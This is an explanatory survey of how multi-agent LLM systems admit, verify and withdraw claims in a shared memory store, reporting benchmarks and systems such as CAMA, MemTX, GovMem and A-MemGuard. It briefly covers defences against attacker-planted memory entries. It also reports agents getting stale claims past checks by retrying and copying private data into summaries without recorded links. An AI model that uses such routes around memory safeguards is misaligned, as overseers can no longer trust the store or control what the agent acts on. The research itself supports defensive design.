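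Suppose C retrieves three entries that derive from the forum post and one from the service's official documentation. The forum group and the documentation group each have a score of 1, so each has a share of one half, and the effective number is 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. A dozen more copies of the forum post would not change this. If the fourth entry belonged half to the documentation group and half to the forum group, the forum group would score 1 and the documentation group 0.5. Their shares would be two thirds and one third, and the effective number would be 1.8. If C retrieved only entries that derive from the forum post, the effective number would be 1.

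This number does not show which answer is right in the example, where one source gives 100 and the other gives 60. To choose between them, CAMA averages the support for each answer within each group, weights the groups by their estimated reliability and adds up the results. The weights depend on whether the evidence came from direct observation, how reliable the agent that wrote it has been, and what type of source it used. C therefore compares one source with one other, instead of three entries with one, and the documentation's answer should score higher if CAMA rates the documentation as more reliable.

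C's search may also have missed the documentation, because a search for similar text tends to return entries that resemble each other. CAMA can take up to three further steps before it answers. It can search again in different words or follow a recorded link from an entry to the one it came from, which may show that two apparent sources are one. It learns when to take these steps from practice questions, with a reward for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and a small penalty for each step.

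Lin and colleagues tested CAMA on three existing sets of questions about long histories. They added paraphrases and summaries of some entries, along with new entries that supplied separate evidence. The table shows results for the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one of the three sets, MemoryAgentBench. MADAM-RAG, the strongest competing method, has several agents work through conflicting evidence together.

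| Method | Right although copies of a wrong answer outnumbered the evidence for the right one | Answer changed after copies were added | Right although the first search missed relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among entries | 33.5% | 44.8% | 4.9% |
| MADAM-RAG | 60.7% | 15.3% | 14.1% |
| CAMA | 71.2% | 7.8% | 36.2% |
| CAMA without grouping | 48.2% | 32.7% | 28.9% |
| CAMA without recorded links as hints | 63.4% | 13.8% | 34.2% |
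| CAMA without new searches | 66.7% | 9.5% | 15.3% |

Simple vote counting did badly because adding copies changed almost half of its answers. CAMA did better than every other method tested on all three sets of questions, and also with a second model. But false majorities still misled it in more than a quarter of the cases where the right answer was outnumbered. When the first search missed relevant evidence, it was wrong nearly two thirds of the time. It also used about four and a half times as much text per question as an agent that just reads the retrieved entries, though half as much as MADAM-RAG.

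Most of the protection against copies came from the grouping. Without the recorded links as hints, CAMA lost some accuracy but still did better than MADAM-RAG, so the network could often recognise related entries from their text. This was probably easier in the tests than it would be in practice, because a paraphrase or summary resembles its original more closely than B's plan does, which turned a claim about the limit into a setting for an import. CAMA had also trained on questions with the same kind of added copies, which may account for part of its lead.

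The recorded links in these tests were complete because Lin and colleagues made the copies themselves. B's plan has no recorded link, so CAMA would have to detect the connection from the wording or find the documentation with a new search. Admission rules that require a claim to have several sources have the same problem, because someone has to decide whether two entries count as two sources.

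## Deciding which claims may enter a shared store

Agent A has read in a forum post that an outside service allows 100 requests a minute, and wants to store the number for its colleagues. If a store accepts every claim of this kind, it fills up with guesses, and if it accepts none, it is useless. Designers therefore need a rule for admission. The rules they have tried differ mainly in what they need to know about a claim:

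| Rule | Lets a claim in when | Needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | An agent proposes it | Nothing |
| Vote | Sources support it and don't contradict it | What each source says |
| Independent support | At least two sources support it that did not copy from each other | The lineage of each source |
| Official source | A source of a trusted type supports it | What type each source really is |
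| Model as judge | A language model approves it | The claim, its sources and related entries |
| Human review | A person approves it | Whatever the person wants to check |

A vote would admit A's number, because one forum post supports it and A has seen nothing that contradicts it. A rule that requires independent support would keep it out, at least until agent B restated the number and the software counted that as a second source. A rule that accepts only official documents would also exclude the forum post, but it would accept the same number from an outdated manual. A model acting as judge can check whether A's claim matches the post, but it would have to look up the limit to check whether the post is correct.

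Some rules select claims for usefulness without assessing whether they are true. In *Learning to Share* (2026), teams of agents work in parallel, and a small language model learns to decide which of their steps would be useful to the other teams. A wrong request limit could easily enter the store, since it looks as useful as the right one.

Claims are easiest to check when the evidence is at hand. *Gamma* (2026) describes agents that keep a record of a physical task and sometimes write down an action they expected but did not see. The software compares each claim with the video frames from that moment, then admits, corrects or rejects it, or holds it back to check again later. Few claims in a company's store come with video, so most rules rely on indirect signs such as agreement or the type of source.

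### A team, a store and a reader

Li and colleagues created the Correlated Promotion Benchmark to test how well such rules work. In its main part, six agents share a store for six rounds. The software gives some of them documents, shows all of them the store's contents, and prompts them for one-sentence claims worth adding. The agents must name the documents and stored entries that each claim rests on. The rule under test then determines whether the claim enters the store, and the software logs every read and write. At the end, a separate agent, the reader, answers a question from the store alone.

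In one scenario, an agent reads in round two that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another agent reads that it has appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent receives a document saying that local records confirm Petra Kyle. All the scenarios are fictional, so no model can know the answer from its training. The researchers know which claims are true and which documents are copies, but the rules can't use this information.

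Li and colleagues tested each rule in 100 runs with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. In each run, one model played all six agents, the reader and, where the rule required one, the judge. Claude Opus 5 also graded whether each of the agents' claims was false. On a sample of 120 claims, it agreed 87 percent of the time with a person who had not seen its grades.

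### What the reader repeats

When the store contained one false entry and no true one, the reader gave the false answer in 97 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. The reader had little choice. It had been told that the entries were vetted, that it should use nothing else, and that it should reply "unknown" if they did not answer the question. It had no documents of its own and could not search for any.

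The figure therefore shows that an agent with no other source passes on what it finds in the store. It doesn't show how often an agent with a web browser or its own observations would believe the same entry. The finding still matters to designers, because when agents have only the store to rely on, nothing is likely to stop an error once it enters.

The reader did much better when a true entry appeared alongside the false one. It gave only the false answer in 15 percent of 160 cases and gave both answers in another 46. Counting both kinds of case, Qwen mentioned the false answer 60 percent of the time and Claude 16 percent. A true entry helped less when it appeared with at least three false ones. The reader then gave only the false answer in 42 percent of 24 cases.

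All these cases came from scenarios like the one about the county board, in which a later document confirmed the truth. The reader may have preferred the true entry partly because it mentioned official records. If two contradictory entries cited no source, the reader might more often be unsure or wrong.

### Which rules kept false claims out

The table gives the range across the four models. The percentage of right answers is calculated only from runs that had a true answer to find, so the last two columns do not add up to 100 percent.

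| Rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Reader gave the false answer | Reader gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independent support | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Official source | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

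The vote hardly helped. Its results with Llama also show that the share of false claims a rule refuses can be misleading. Llama's agents kept restating the same claims, mostly without citing anything, and the vote refused 89 percent of their 604 false ones. Yet the reader gave the false answer in 45 percent of runs, compared with 47 percent when the store admitted everything, because a repeated claim has to be admitted only once to reach the reader.

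As judges, Qwen and Gemma approved nearly every claim. Llama and Claude rejected many, but they rejected true and false claims about equally often. Llama admitted 33 percent of the false claims and 32 percent of the true ones, and Claude admitted 47 and 44 percent. Their rejections reduced the reader's false answers by more than half with both models. Right answers rose from 68 to 78 percent with Llama but fell from 73 to 40 percent with Claude.

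Li and colleagues also tested the judges on a separate set of 400 prepared cases, where the correct decision was to admit a claim only if it had enough independent sources. Claude wrongly approved 8 percent of the claims it should have held back, while the other models wrongly approved 23 to 29 percent. But Claude kept more than half of all claims private, and it made the correct decision in 41 percent of cases, the lowest rate of any judge.

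Requiring independent support kept out most false claims, but it kept out an even larger share of the true ones. In the 60 basic runs, where no agent received two documents making the same claim, this rule admitted nothing with any of the models. The rule used only the sources cited for a single claim, and where corroboration existed, another agent usually had it. A better version would combine the evidence that different agents cite for the same claim. Even that version would keep out anything only one agent had learned, such as what a customer said on the phone.

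Trusting only official sources gave the fewest false answers, and the reader was still right in about six runs out of ten. How often it was right depended heavily on the documents each scenario supplied. It was right in 90 percent of the runs with conflicting claims like those about the county board, but in none of the runs that combined a background fact with later information, where the rule admitted nothing.

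The rule's low rate of false answers also depends on how few runs included a false document with an official label. Li and colleagues gave a false document that label in ten of every 100 runs, and every false claim that the rule admitted came from those runs.

### Rewording, labels and independent errors

In some runs, Li and colleagues gave one agent a document with a false claim and a second document that copied it. They varied the wording of the copy and its label. The table shows how often the reader ended up giving the false answer:

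| Rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy with an official label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Model as judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Official source | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Independent support, comparing wording | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Independent support, comparing meaning | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Independent support, true lineage known | 0% | 0% | 0% |

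The usual way to remove copies is to treat two texts as one source if their wording is similar enough. A copy that is reworded enough therefore counts as a second source. This is a serious weakness in a shared store, because agents constantly reword each other's claims.

Comparing meaning works much better. A model checks whether two texts imply each other, and if they do, the software counts them as one source. Li and colleagues tested this only with Qwen and Claude. The method could also count two honest witnesses who say the same thing as one source, but it rarely did so in these tests, perhaps because the independent documents differed in more than their wording.

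Under the rule that trusts official sources, the false claim entered the store in 35 of 40 runs when its reworded copy carried the label of an official register. The rule can be no more reliable than whoever assigns the labels. If an agent assigns them, it may well mistake a page that quotes a register for the register itself.

In the last row, the software knew exactly which documents were copies, which no real system can count on. This stopped every false claim that had only copies behind it. Li and colleagues then tested whether it also separated true claims from false ones, by giving both the same kinds of support. The independent documents in this test all had an official label. The table shows how often each claim entered the store:

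| Rule | Exact copy: false / true | Reworded copy: false / true | Independent document: false / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as judge | 55% / 50% | 57% / 55% | 80% / 93% |
| Official source | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 100% |
| Independent support, comparing wording | 0% / 0% | 72% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
| Independent support, true lineage known | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 90% |

Even when the software could identify every copy, it admitted nearly every false claim that had an independent second source. It also refused every true claim whose second source was a copy. A claim's lineage shows how many independent sources it has, but independent sources can contain the same error. For example, two agents might find the service's old request limit on two different websites that were once correct.

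Independent support can still help identify true claims, because outside the laboratory independent sources agree more often on true claims than on false ones. Li and colleagues deliberately gave both kinds of claim equal independent support. Their test therefore shows that a false claim with two independent sources will get in, but not how often such claims occur. The test is also small, with ten runs for each combination of model, document type, and true or false claim.

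### Mem0 and A-MemGuard as filters

Li and colleagues also tested parts of two published systems. One of them, Mem0, is among the products that turned Kwon's hearsay into confident statements. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues explain in *Mem0* (2025) that a language model compares each new claim with the ten most similar entries. It then adds the claim, merges it into an existing entry, deletes an entry that the claim contradicts, or does nothing. These steps are meant to keep the store consistent and free of repetition, but the model never checks whether the new claim is true. It may therefore delete a true entry that a false claim contradicts.

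With Mem0 as the store and no other rule, 50 to 62 percent of the runs ended with a false claim in the store, about the same as with an ordinary store. The reader's false answers also changed little. Mem0 removed duplicates by merging 86 percent of the claims admitted from Llama's agents into existing entries, but it mostly merged false claims with false entries already in the store.

Mem0's *AI memory management for LLMs and agents* describes a newer version that only adds facts and does not overwrite or delete older ones at this stage. A false claim can no longer erase a true entry, but both remain, and the developer's own software has to determine which is current.

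Wei, Yang and colleagues designed *A-MemGuard* (2025) to catch entries that an attacker has planted. When an agent retrieves several entries, the software works out the line of reasoning each one leads to and discards any entry whose reasoning differs from the rest. In tests with an agent that handles health records, this reduced an attack's success rate from 100 percent to between 6 and 36 percent. The method relies on nearly all stored entries being sound, so that a planted one stands out.

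Li and colleagues repurposed A-MemGuard's consistency check to screen new claims, comparing each with its cited sources and the five most similar entries. The check refused none of the false claims from Qwen's or Claude's agents, 1 percent of those from Gemma's and 18 percent of those from Llama's. Yet it held back about half of all claims from Claude's agents, including a third of the true ones. The false claims passed because they agreed with the documents they cited. This shows that a consistency check can miss an honest mistake when the source contains the same mistake, but it is not a fair test of how well A-MemGuard stops attackers.

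### Does reading the store make things worse?

Li and colleagues measured the effect of the write-back loop by repeating the 60 basic runs with the store hidden from the six agents. The reader could still see the store, which admitted every claim.

| | Qwen, store visible | Qwen, store hidden | Claude, store visible | Claude, store hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims proposed per run | 1.3 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 2.2 |
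| False claims proposed per run | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False claims stored in all runs | 33 | 33 | 28 | 27 |
| Reader gave the false answer | 30% | 25% | 27% | 23% |

When Claude's agents could not read the store, they proposed about three quarters fewer claims, but the number of false claims stored fell only from 28 to 27. Li and colleagues conclude that the loop adds agreement to falsehoods already supplied by the documents. Their figures suggest a weaker effect for these two models, because the agents proposed as many false claims without the store as with it. Most of what Claude added after reading the store therefore did not repeat a falsehood. Elsewhere in the benchmark, Claude's agents often wrote hedged remarks about a false claim without asserting it.

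Li and colleagues did not test the most worrying cases. When a store admits everything, a false claim gets in the first time an agent proposes it, so repeating it doesn't affect admission. Repetition could matter much more under a rule that counts supporters, but they did not try one. They also left out Llama, whose agents proposed 735 false claims in 100 runs, compared with 62 for Qwen's. If the loop does serious harm with any of the four models, it probably does so with Llama.

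The test also gives a reason not to rely on agents to report where their claims come from. Claude's agents named a stored entry as the basis for 189 of their roughly 500 claims. But hiding the store eliminated about 370 claims, so many others probably depended on it too. A rule based only on declared links would have counted those undeclared claims as new evidence.

### Sending doubtful claims to a person

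When software can't tell whether a claim is safe to store, it can send the claim to someone who might be able to. GovMem, which Qi, Xu and Li describe in *When Not to Write Memory* (2026), does this. It gathers similar observations from agents' records and estimates how many are independent, counting those that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event as one. It then looks for evidence against the claim and checks where the claim applies. Finally, it stores the claim, rejects it or sends it for review.

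Qi and colleagues measure false promotion, the share of stored claims that should not have been stored. Li and colleagues' benchmark instead measures the share of false claims that get in. In tests with synthetic data, the false promotion rate was 59.7 percent for counting repetitions and 4.0 percent for GovMem. GovMem still stored 96 percent of the good claims and sent 15 percent of all claims for review. But the researchers had built the data around the same signals that GovMem uses, so it was bound to do fairly well.

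They also tried it on 120 candidate claims from their own project's records, which people had labelled as safe or unsafe to store. The table compares it with other rules, including one that sends a person every claim that lacks independent support. The counts for that rule are calculated from its published rates.

| Rule | Stored automatically | Of these, unsafe | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
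| Count repetitions | 120 | 53 | 0 |
| Check source and scope | 105 | 39 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 | 45 |
| Review all claims without independent support | 61 | 2 | 59 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 83 |

GovMem made one mistake but left 83 of the 120 claims for a person to review. The simple rule made two mistakes, needed 24 fewer reviews and stored about twice as many good claims. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem doesn't beat the simple rule. Doing 24 more reviews to keep out one bad entry might be worthwhile if the entries concern drug doses, but hardly if they concern request limits. With so few mistakes, though, the difference between one and two could be due to chance.

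Results on other people's data were much worse. Qi and colleagues took 133 candidate claims from public records of coding agents, including 72 that GovMem had approved and 11 that had passed a check for signs of verification. Human reviewers found none of the 133 safe to store automatically. They rejected 114, including all 11 that had passed the verification check, and marked the other 19 for further review. The signs of verification were typically text like a testing program's standard output, which had nothing to do with whether the claim was true.

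Coding agents may still learn things worth storing. The researchers chose these candidates because they were important or borderline, and many had already looked suspicious. A true claim could also fail, for instance because it was useful only in the debugging session it described.

Human reviewers can also be wrong. Two reviewers independently labelled the 133 claims and agreed on only 59 percent, not much better than chance. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a claim or review it further, and they never agreed that a claim was safe. This kind of disagreement does little to let bad claims in, but it means that sending a claim for review may just postpone the decision, especially if the reviewer sees only the same limited evidence as the software.

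Qi and colleagues prepared a test of whether false entries affect agents' later decisions but did not run it. Li and colleagues' study provides part of the answer, though its reader only had to answer questions, not act on what it read.

### Storing a claim without treating it as fact

All these rules are less risky if storing a claim doesn't immediately allow agents to act on it. Li, Wang and colleagues take this approach in *MemTX* (2026), a separate paper by some of the researchers behind the benchmark. Each new entry starts as tentative, and agents can't take irreversible actions, such as paying a refund, while certain tentative entries await a decision.

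To be accepted, an entry must pass four checks. The agent that wrote it must be at least 60 percent confident, unless the source has a very high authority score. The entry must still be in date, and it must not conflict with an accepted entry from a more authoritative source or derive from an entry that someone is withdrawing. If two different sources of equal authority disagree, the system asks the user.

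A's guess about the request limit might fail the confidence check because A wrote "probably". But if an agent first summarised the guess as "the service allows 100 requests a minute", the agent might report much more confidence, and the entry could pass. The check works only if the claim still includes the original doubts when the software checks it.

The result of a check can also stay with an entry after admission. In *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, the software records how well an entry did when it was checked, how agents have used it and which entries conflict with it. The software later uses this record to rank, merge and retire entries. Agents completed more tasks with this method than when the software checked entries only once, on admission. The tests measured success at tasks such as using websites, not the spread of false claims. Still, a label such as "one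 forum post, not checked" would be easy to keep with A's number, and would give agent C a reason to look up the real limit before using it.

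## Withdrawing a false claim after others have used it

Suppose that on day 15, agent C reads the service's own documentation and learns that the limit is 60 requests a minute, not 100. By now, other entries depend on the summary from day 7. Agent B used it for the import plan and then calculated how long 36,000 requests would take. C wrote on day 12 that the limit was confirmed. A fourth agent, D, noted that the service limits requests, at first because of the summary and later also because of an error message. These entries need different treatment:

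```
Forum post: 100 requests a minute
 |
 +- Summary, day 7: "allows 100 a minute"          withdraw
     |
     +- B's plan: "send 100 requests a minute"     rebuild (60)
     |   |
     |   +- "36,000 requests will take 6 hours"    rebuild (10 hours)
     |
     +- C's note: "limit confirmed: 100"           withdraw
     |
     +- D's note: "the service limits requests"    keep (error message)
```

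Deleting only the summary would leave the four entries below it, and C's note would still look like a confirmation. Retraction therefore means withdrawing a stored claim and whatever agents derived from it. But deleting everything below the summary would also remove D's note, which is true and has its own evidence. And if B has already promised a customer that the import will take six hours, changing the store can't undo that promise.

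Many memory systems delete only the original entry and leave the records derived from it. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, had Claude Sonnet build a network of linked facts and summaries from 300 abstracts on cancer research, 61 of them from retracted papers. Once the retracted papers no longer counted as evidence, 32.2 percent of searches returned something the model would not have produced without them. Deleting the facts that came directly from those papers lowered this only to 28.0 percent, because most of the affected content was in summaries and inferred links. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six existing memory systems after a source had been deleted, corrected or replaced, and found that agents could still access 70 to 94 percent of the affected records.

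### How well people recover from an error

People also keep using information after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual experiment. People read 10 to 15 short statements about an event. One statement suggests a cause, and a later one corrects it. The best-known version, published by Johnson and Seifert in 1994, describes a warehouse fire that an early report blames on carelessly stored flammable materials. Many people who remember the correction still refer to the materials when answering questions about the fire.

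One explanation, which Johnson and Seifert call the editing problem in *Memory and Discredited Information*, is that people draw conclusions from the false report before they see the correction and can't find and change them all afterwards. This also describes a shared store fairly well, but it doesn't fully explain what people do. In the 1994 experiments, people who got the correction immediately relied on the false report as much as people who got it later, although they presumably had fewer conclusions to change.

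Giving people another explanation for the fire did reduce the effect. According to *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, researchers disagree about whether people recall the false report without its correction or have trouble updating their picture of the event. The second view fits this result, because a bare correction leaves the fire without a cause. This suggests that C should store the correct request limit as well as withdraw the wrong one. Agents probably benefit too, since in the tests of admission rules the reader repeated a false claim much less often when the store also contained a true one.

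How much a withdrawn claim continues to influence people depends on the story. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, 65 percent of people who read a plain correction about the warehouse fire acknowledged the correction but still referred to the false cause at least once. For a story about a van crash, the figure was 22 percent. *Did he or didn't he* reports mixed evidence that withdrawn claims continue to affect impressions of people. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), telling people about this effect in advance made them rely less on the outdated information, but they still used it.

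In these experiments, people learn that a claim is wrong. In the film experiment by Edelson and colleagues, participants instead learned that the source was worthless, yet they kept about 41 percent of the errors they had adopted from the group. The participants had first taken a memory test alone, three days after watching the film, and rated their confidence in each answer, according to the Weizmann Institute, where part of the team worked.

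*Following the Crowd*, the paper on the experiment, reports that people conformed even when their first memory had been strong and accurate. In brain scans, greater activity in the amygdala and a stronger connection between it and the hippocampus predicted the lasting errors but not the temporary ones. This suggests that some of the damage happened before anyone tried to undo it.

Learning that a source was worthless can also completely remove its effect on memory. In *Enlightenment beats prejudice*, participants remembered two men as more typical of their supposed occupations than the original descriptions had been. A week later, some participants learned that the occupations were made up, and their memory became as accurate as that of a control group. The experiment was not designed to show why, but people may have used the occupations to fill gaps while answering, so that nothing lasting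 had changed. An agent that has only read a false entry is in a similar position, since it can start its next session without the entry, but if it has stored its own conclusion based on the entry, it will find that conclusion again.

### Beliefs that keep their reasons

Software can avoid the editing problem if it records what each conclusion depends on. In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that does this for another program's beliefs. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains that each belief is either IN, meaning the program currently accepts it, or OUT. Each belief has one or more justifications, each listing other beliefs it follows from. A belief is IN if everything in at least one of its justifications is IN.

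D's note that the service limits requests has two justifications, the summary and the error message. When the summary goes OUT, the note stays IN because the error message still supports it. B's estimate of six hours has one justification, which requires both the plan and the number of requests, so the estimate goes OUT when the plan does, even though the number of requests is still right.

The rule can fail when beliefs support each other in a circle. Suppose B updates the plan and cites C's note as confirmation, while C's note cites B's plan. Each now has a justification that is IN, so both could survive after the summary is withdrawn. The program must therefore check that every belief traces back to something outside the circle. Agents that reread and restate each other's entries could easily create such circles.

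In 1986, Johan de Kleer proposed a version that stores the starting points instead of the intermediate steps. Each belief has a label listing the sets of assumptions that would be enough to support it:

```
"the service limits requests"         {forum post}  or  {error message}
"36,000 requests will take 6 hours"   {forum post, number of requests}
```

To withdraw the forum post, the program crosses out every set that contains it. The program then keeps the first belief, which still has one set, and drops the second, which has none. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *PACMI*) point out that this version also lets several contexts exist side by side. An agent could work out the import time for a limit of 100 and for a limit of 60 before anyone has settled which limit is right.

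Around 1990, David Bridgeland and Michael Huhns extended Doyle's approach to several agents, each with its own beliefs and justifications. If agents share a belief, at least one of them must have a justification for it, and the others can hold it because that agent does. If that agent gives it up, the others must too, unless one of them has its own justification. Under this rule, B could accept the limit because A believed it, but B and C could not keep believing it only because of each other.

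Designers have started to apply these ideas to language models. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026) uses Doyle's rule in a design for an organisation's shared store, with updates every five minutes. *TRACE* (2026), a system for groups of agents, has a model look for earlier statements that a new observation might undermine. A second step checks each statement against the observation. For example, a change of destination invalidates a travel plan, whereas a later conversation about trains does not. The model may still miss dependencies. Doyle's and de Kleer's programs did not have this problem, because the reasoning program supplied a justification with each conclusion. A language model gives a justification only when asked, and it may be wrong.

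### MemTX

In MemTX, the system by Li and colleagues that stores new claims as tentative, a record moves through five stages, and three other states are for records with problems:

```
raw -> tentative -> validated -> committed -> action-safe

quarantined   failed a check, or needs rebuilding
superseded    a newer accepted value has replaced it
revoked       permanently withdrawn
```

In MemTX, an agent works from a snapshot, a fixed view of the store from when it started. Suppose B starts work while the store lists the limit as 100, and C's correction to 60 is accepted before B finishes. If B then tries to commit 100, MemTX rejects it as a late write, even if B's source has more authority than C's. MemTX compares authority only when neither write is late. It also rejects any entry that would make private information public.

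Tentative records block an irreversible action only when they are outside the agent's snapshot, as the agent's own unfinished notes are. At the highest risk level, the snapshot must also contain at least one action-safe record. This requirement is weak because even an action-safe record unrelated to the action meets it. The tests with language models mainly used lower risk levels, where this requirement doesn't apply.

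When someone withdraws a record, MemTX follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. It revokes derived beliefs and quarantines summaries and copies until an agent rebuilds them from the remaining sources. It logs reversible actions as needing a compensating action and lists irreversible ones as leaked. If B's promise to the customer was linked to the plan, the promise would be listed as leaked, and someone could write to the customer.

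MemTX is cruder than Doyle's system in that it deactivates everything derived from a withdrawn record, even records that have other support. If D's note was linked to the summary, MemTX would revoke it, and D would have to store it again based on the error message.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 scripted cases, of which 60 contained a trap and 30 were ordinary tasks that an overcautious system would fail. They also wrote 56 harder cases, most of which combine several problems. Fixed rules determined whether the right claims were in the store at the end, and whether agents had completed the legitimate actions and avoided the forbidden ones. The rivals were five published systems, which the researchers reimplemented, and three of these again with one feature of MemTX added. The table shows the share of cases each passed:

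| Model | MemTX, 90 cases | Best published system | Best with an added feature | MemTX, 56 hard cases | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 67% | 82% | 88% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81% | 58% | 68% | 52% | 45% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94% | 67% | 83% | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 66% | 81% | 91% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 62% | 78% | 93% | 77% |

MemTX did best except on the 90 cases with GPT-5.5, where it roughly tied with a version of its rival Cordon that had the added ability to withdraw derived records. Adding that ability alone raised Cordon's score by 10 to 17 percentage points, which is good evidence that tracking derivations matters. In a separate test with 24 refund tasks, MemTX prevented every irreversible action based on a wrong value, while the rivals allowed such an action in 13 to 50 percent of tasks.

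The researchers wrote the cases around the failures that MemTX is designed to prevent, so its good performance is unsurprising. The results show that its parts work on those failures, but not how common those failures are. Treating summaries differently from beliefs did not change the scores, although it does produce a more useful log.

### Going back to an earlier state

*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, despite having almost the same name. Before an update, the system saves a list of which version of each entry is active. If the update goes wrong, it restores that list. It can do this without identifying which records the fault changed, so it doesn't need links between records.

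In the hardest test, MemTxn restored the complete list in all 272 runs. A simpler method, which undid only the entry the update was supposed to change, failed in all 136 runs where the fault had also affected other records. The tests used artificial faults in single updates, and Cui and colleagues do not claim that MemTxn can handle repeated faults or several agents writing at once.

C could apply the same idea to the request limit by restoring the store to its state before A's first note. This would remove the summary, B's plan and C's confirmation, even if nobody had recorded how they were connected, but it would also deactivate D's note and everything else agents had learned in the two weeks since. Restoring a snapshot therefore makes sense when someone notices a fault quickly. If the error has been in the store for some time, it makes more sense to follow the derivations.

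MemTxn would not have kept the forum claim out. It accepts an update if the words of the new value appear in the cited source in the same order, and the forum post did contain the number 100. In one test, this rule accepted all 60 supported updates and rejected all 179 altered ones. When entries conflict, MemTxn gives priority to the later one. In one test question, this led it to answer that the French director Cédric Klapisch is a citizen of Malaysia, which was scored as correct because it matched the later statement.

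Whichever method C uses, the store should keep a record of the withdrawal. Otherwise, an agent that finds the forum post on day 20 could store the same number again. PACMI keeps replaced records for questions about the past but ranks them lower for questions about the present. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests a filter that stops agents from writing back a deleted value. The filter matches only the exact wording, so a paraphrase would probably get through.

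### Links that nobody recorded

MemTX can repair only information that agents have linked to its source. In one group of the hard cases, an agent copies private information into a shared summary without naming the source, and then acts on it. Every system failed all of these cases with every model. MemTX blocks such a summary when the agent names the source, but here it had no link to check.

An agent can also get past the checks by trying again. After MemTX rejects B's late claim that the limit is 100, B may start over. Its new snapshot already includes C's correction, so the claim no longer counts as late, and the source with more authority wins. With three of the five models, retrying got stale claims past every system tested.

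Even a few missing links do a lot of harm. MemoRepair, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, first blocks access to everything derived from a bad source and then rebuilds what it can. With a complete record of derivations, it left none of the affected records available. The researchers then removed links at random:

| Links removed | Affected records still available |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
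| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

One missing link can prevent the software from finding any of the records beyond it. If the software can reach a record only through a chain of n links, and each link is missing with probability p, it will miss the record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a chain of 19 links, that probability is 17.4 percent when 1 percent of links are missing and 62.3 percent when 5 percent are, close to the measured figures. The chains in the request-limit example are much shorter, so losing 1 percent of links would matter less there.

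The best time for an agent to record a link between an entry and its evidence is when it writes the entry, because the evidence is usually still in its context window. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Tether, a system that does this. In one of the paper's simulated histories, an agent checks that a software library is safe to publish. The result depends on a model the library uses and on the key that signs the model. Many sessions later, a notice announces that the key is no longer valid but doesn't mention the library.

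Agents with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62 percent of the items that had become unsafe in this way, even though every record had been true when they wrote it. Agents with Tether published 0.3 percent, but between 9.4 and 22.1 percent when they learned about the dependencies in a different session from the check. Treating every earlier check as invalid after any failure was as safe as Tether at its best, but required 32 percent more checks.

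Agents can also record the wrong links. Choudhary asked Claude to list, for each item in the medical network, every set of sources that would be enough on its own to support it, much like de Kleer's labels. To test a list, Choudhary removed the withdrawn evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the conclusion. For claims that two names meant the same thing, the lists were right 68 percent of the time in one test and 85 percent in another. For summaries, they were right only about a third of the time, and every error would have kept a summary that should have been removed.

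The errors were largely due to the format, because each list covered a whole summary and evidence for one sentence could keep all the others from being withdrawn. When Claude listed the evidence for each sentence separately, the lists were right 100 and 88 percent of the time. Choudhary also tried relying on the lists for everything except summaries and deleting every summary that drew on the retracted papers. This reduced the share of contaminated searches to 0.4 percent. But the test measures what Claude would still conclude, and Claude might reach a conclusion from its training that none of the remaining papers supports.

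Rebuilding the network without the retracted papers would avoid the need for links, but it would also change many other items. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, almost five times the 6,248 that changed when Choudhary left out the retracted papers. Software can log what an agent read before it wrote an entry, but *MemShift* (2026) notes that such a log only approximates what the entry depended on. B may have read ten entries and used one, or used something it learned elsewhere.

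### Notes that nobody rechecks

A recorded link helps only if someone follows it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six notes from earlier work, each with a link to the record behind it, and let them look up two of the records before making a decision. One note warned against offering a particular discount because the discount had lost customers. In some versions, a newer record withdrew the warning, but nobody had updated the note. An agent that followed the link would see both the original record and the newer one.

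In tests with six models, agents looked up the warning in only about one case in five. When the warning was out of date, they still followed it 77 percent of the time. Nakayashiki then replaced one of the agent's two choices with the record behind the warning, and the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Agents usually followed the correction once they saw it. A test with ten other models gave a similar result.

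Agents checked the same note much more often when it contained no warning, in about two thirds of cases. The experiment doesn't establish why, but they may have taken the warning as settled. In a later test, agents looked up the warning in 17 percent of cases when they had two checks and in 89 percent when they had four.

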